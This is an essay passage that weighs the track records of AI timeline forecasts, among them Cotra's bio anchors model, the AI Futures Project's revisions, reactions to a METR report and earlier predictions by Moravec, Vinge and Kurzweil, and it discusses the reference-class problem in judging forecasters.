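Nobody has tested Cotra's own training requirement either. Alexander thinks her anchors fit well with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is only his impression. He also checks her horizon lengths against METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete. By early 2026 AI could do most tasks that take a person seconds and was approaching tasks that take a day, but it had not transformed the economy, so he rules out the shortest horizon. This check is loose because METR measures how long a task takes a person, which is not what Cotra meant by a horizon.

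### Would one better number have fixed the date?

A reader who commented on the retrospective suggested instead that social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The reader was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty.

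Alexander replied that he had looked into this and now believed it less. Cotra had found almost no research on the speed of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose another value, and most of her other inputs were about right. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date in 2020.

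The reader is right that correcting one cell in a spreadsheet doesn't tell us what its maker would have done with the corrected answer. As the reader also admitted, it is very hard to refute the suspicion that pressure shaped the 2020 forecast. If pressure did shape it, it unexpectedly pushed a member of a community known for expecting AI soon towards a date that now looks too late.

Nostalgebraist, one of Cotra's critics, mainly objected that her whole model rested on Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing. That objection turned out not to matter much, but his aside about algorithms was valuable. Yudkowsky, another critic, expected AI before the 2050s because he thought either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better. Alexander sees no sign, as of early 2026, of the new paradigm Yudkowsky had stressed, but he credits the reasoning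 because deep learning did succeed early.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did best. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also complained that she had entered single values for the most important rates instead of ranges, which would have shown how uncertain the date was. That flaw helps explain why the model's probability for dates around 2030 was so low.

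### Which way the dates moved

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised the chance of it arriving by 2030 to about 15%, and by 2050 to about 60%. Part of the shift came from requiring less of a transformative system. In 2020 she had imagined that it would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but by 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She said the changes came largely from thinking and talking to people, not from events. Those people included Shulman and Kokotajlo, who may have influenced her through better arguments or just through their own forecasts.

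The AI Futures Project's forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their forecasts use different milestones, so the table gives the milestone for each.

| When | Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra's model | Transformative AI | Median around 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | Median around 2040 |
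| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | A company would sooner lose all its human researchers than do without AI | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the project's update | The same | Likely in 2027 |

Cotra's revision and the project's latest ones go in the same direction, which suggests that both had reacted too slowly. During 2025, however, the project had moved its dates later, which complicates this. If AI does replace human researchers in 2027, the project's forecast in early 2025 was more accurate than the one it made after another year of evidence. If it doesn't, the November update was an overreaction. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, describes a similar swing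 in wider opinion. Short timelines became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models, lost support during 2025 and returned in early 2026. It says AI was "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful throughout.

These dates break the pattern that strong AI is always thirty years away. Under that pattern, a median of 2052 in 2020 would have become about 2058 by now. Instead, Cotra's forecast wait shrank from about thirty years in 2020 to eighteen in 2022. A change like that doesn't come from just repeating a comfortable distance, though it could still reflect the mood among a forecaster's friends.

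Much of the apparent agreement among the November 2026 revisions traces back to METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research more than their 2025 scenario expected at this stage, and reached this level five months early. If research doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone sped it up about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8). The ends of METR's wider range give 1.2 and 2.4 times, so the five-month figure is much less certain than it sounds.

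Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly towards earlier dates, and wrote that AI was speeding up research more than he had realised or expected. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR, though not on that report, and thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects further revisions prompted by the report and has a section on the many people it didn't persuade. These are all interpretations of one set of observations, not outcomes, so they can't show that the earlier forecasts were right.

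### Predictions that came due

Short-range forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In December 2024 Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025, and she later graded them. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The main exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, on which OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She had underestimated the leading AI companies' yearly revenue, predicting about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects the starting figure was too low, which would make her miss smaller.

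Cotra's next set of forecasts erred in the other direction. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and she raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The measurement was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of those at least once.

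Cotra made a similar mistake in 2020, when she also gave more weight to a slower rate of progress although a faster one was available. This time she started from the trend since 2019, which implied less than 20 hours, and rounded up a little. The trend since the start of 2024 implied about 43 hours, and the trend in 2025 alone implied 54. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records a similar correction from another AI safety group, which had expected progress in 2026 to be slower than in 2025 and then decided it would be faster.

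Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' inputs, also tended to forecast too low. Its superforecasters predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports a wider review of AI benchmarks from 2022 to 2025 in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress.

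### Have the people who worried early been right?

Some people conclude more broadly that the community which took AI seriously a decade ago has been right so often that its forecasts now deserve extra trust. A journalist who attended effective altruism's main conference in 2015 has argued this at length. At the time, he was dismayed to find the movement preoccupied with a technology that didn't exist, and wrote an article saying so. He had assumed that if AI mattered that much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those groups were poor guides, and that the people he met were right to stake their careers on AI.

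He now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so anyone who discounts Cotra's views because of her employer should discount his too. But he is also admitting a mistake, and his testimony goes against what he published before he had that job.

A harder problem is that much of what the community got right was vague. The journalist credits people with being open to the idea that AI might become hugely important and improve quickly. That view was less common in 2015 than it is now, and it took some independence to hold. But it includes no date, so it doesn't help us choose between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2040. A sceptic replying to him pointed out that films had familiarised the public with dangerous superintelligent machines since 1968. But the sceptic conceded that he had once thought Cotra's dates "ludicrously optimistic" and that the community had been right about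 AI's progress, or even too pessimistic about it.

People also remember successes more easily than failures. The essay names conference guests who went on to help found Anthropic, shape its AI system Claude or start a research organisation. It doesn't name everyone who spoke confidently about AI that weekend, and nobody seems to have kept a full list. To calculate a success rate, someone would have to collect all the community's dated predictions from 2015, including the failed ones. The journalist calls Cotra's predictions for 2025 very accurate, but she graded them less favourably herself. He may still be right that she did better than most people, but checking that would require the other forecasters' scores.

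Enthusiasts for AI also have a history of naming dates that passed. Alexander's 2022 essay, excerpted in *Bio Anchors*, an archive page, gives several examples:

- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that strong AI would come in 2010.
- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, said in 1993 that it would come by 2023, though he may have been joking about the thirty-year habit.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, wrote in 2001 that it would come in 2023.

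The journalist cites the Extropians, technological optimists of the 1990s, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. These misses vary in size. Moravec forecast 22 years ahead and was at least 16 years too early. Kurzweil also forecast 22 years ahead, but if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, his error will look small, and he will have done far better than people who thought strong AI was centuries away.

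### Whose record counts?

To use a track record, a reader has to decide which past forecasts resemble the new one. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Every forecast belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the forecast itself doesn't determine which group to use.

| Group | Record so far | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 growth rates too low; 2025 benchmark forecasts too high; 2026 task-length forecast apparently too low | Mostly too slow |
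| Open Philanthropy's timeline models | Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates both too low | Too slow |
| AI Futures Project | Dates moved later, then earlier; main forecasts not yet due | Unknown |
| Forecasts based on comparing computers with brains | Moravec's date too early; Cotra's now looks too late | Both |
| People who publicly expected strong AI within decades | Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil too early; many later forecasters surprised by the speed of progress | Both |

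The same report can therefore come from a forecaster who has tended to expect slow progress and from a tradition with several premature dates. A critic can cite the tradition's record while a defender cites the forecaster's, and both will be quoting real results. They can also widen the groups at will. Elon Musk predicted in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away, and someone could group him with Cotra as a technology optimist, though their methods have little in common.

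Asking why a past forecast failed, and whether the new one repeats the mistake, can help narrow the choice. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thinks Moravec erred because he considered the computation needed to run a human-level system but ignored what it takes to train one. Cotra's model is mainly about training, so Moravec's error is weak evidence that her forecast would be too early. It is somewhat better evidence that the method can omit something important, as her model also did.

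Individual forecasters' records are the easiest to compare with a new forecast, but they are short. Cotra has made two public long-range forecasts and a few sets of yearly ones, and errors within a set tend to occur together. A movement's record is longer, but it mixes careful and careless people and usually depends on who is recalling it. A forecaster's own results should count for more than the movement's record, which readers should rely on only when the forecaster has no results.

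### The reader who moved to a later date

A reader in 2020 might have seen that Cotra's model gave even odds by about 2050, and moved to a later date because the model came from people who already expected AI soon. That would have meant assuming slower growth in computation, slower progress in algorithms, or a larger training requirement than Cotra had used.

Progress since then has gone against the first two assumptions. At the observed rate, effective compute grows about 140,000-fold in five years, while at the rate Cotra and Davidson assumed, the same growth would have taken a little over nine. By 2025 AI developers had therefore reached roughly the point the model expected in 2029, and a reader who had slowed the model further would have had an even less accurate forecast. The superforecasters, for example, assumed slower growth in spending and slower hardware progress. Their inputs reduced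 the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030 from 8% to 3%, at a time when compute was growing faster than even Cotra had assumed.

In 2020, a reader who knew only that Cotra belonged to the same broad tradition as Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil had some reason to expect another premature date. Moravec's date had passed, and Vinge's and Kurzweil's were close, with little sign of strong AI. But Cotra's published report contained better evidence. Most of the judgement calls it describes had already made her date later, so a reader who then added years for her supposed enthusiasm was adding a second correction to hers.

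Other readers could have responded to the model's origin without making this mistake. Those who ignored Cotra's report would have missed a useful warning, but they would have kept their original probability and could have raised it as they watched AI improve. If readers had instead taken the origin as a reason to read more closely, they would have found Cotra's admission that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. They would then have known to watch her estimate of that rate, even if they didn't yet know that the true rate was faster.

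Transformative AI might still arrive in 2070 if today's methods stall or if it needs far more computation than the anchors suggest. The reader would then have been right about the date despite being wrong about the growth rates that can be checked so far. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median is 2050, evidently think a long wait is possible.

Cotra's record also doesn't justify moving every forecast from this community earlier. The AI Futures Project's dates are already decades earlier than her 2020 median, rest on different evidence, and come partly from people who had always thought her model's dates were too late. Someone who now moves a 2027 forecast earlier because "these people always underestimate AI" is making the same kind of adjustment as the reader in 2020, but in the opposite direction.
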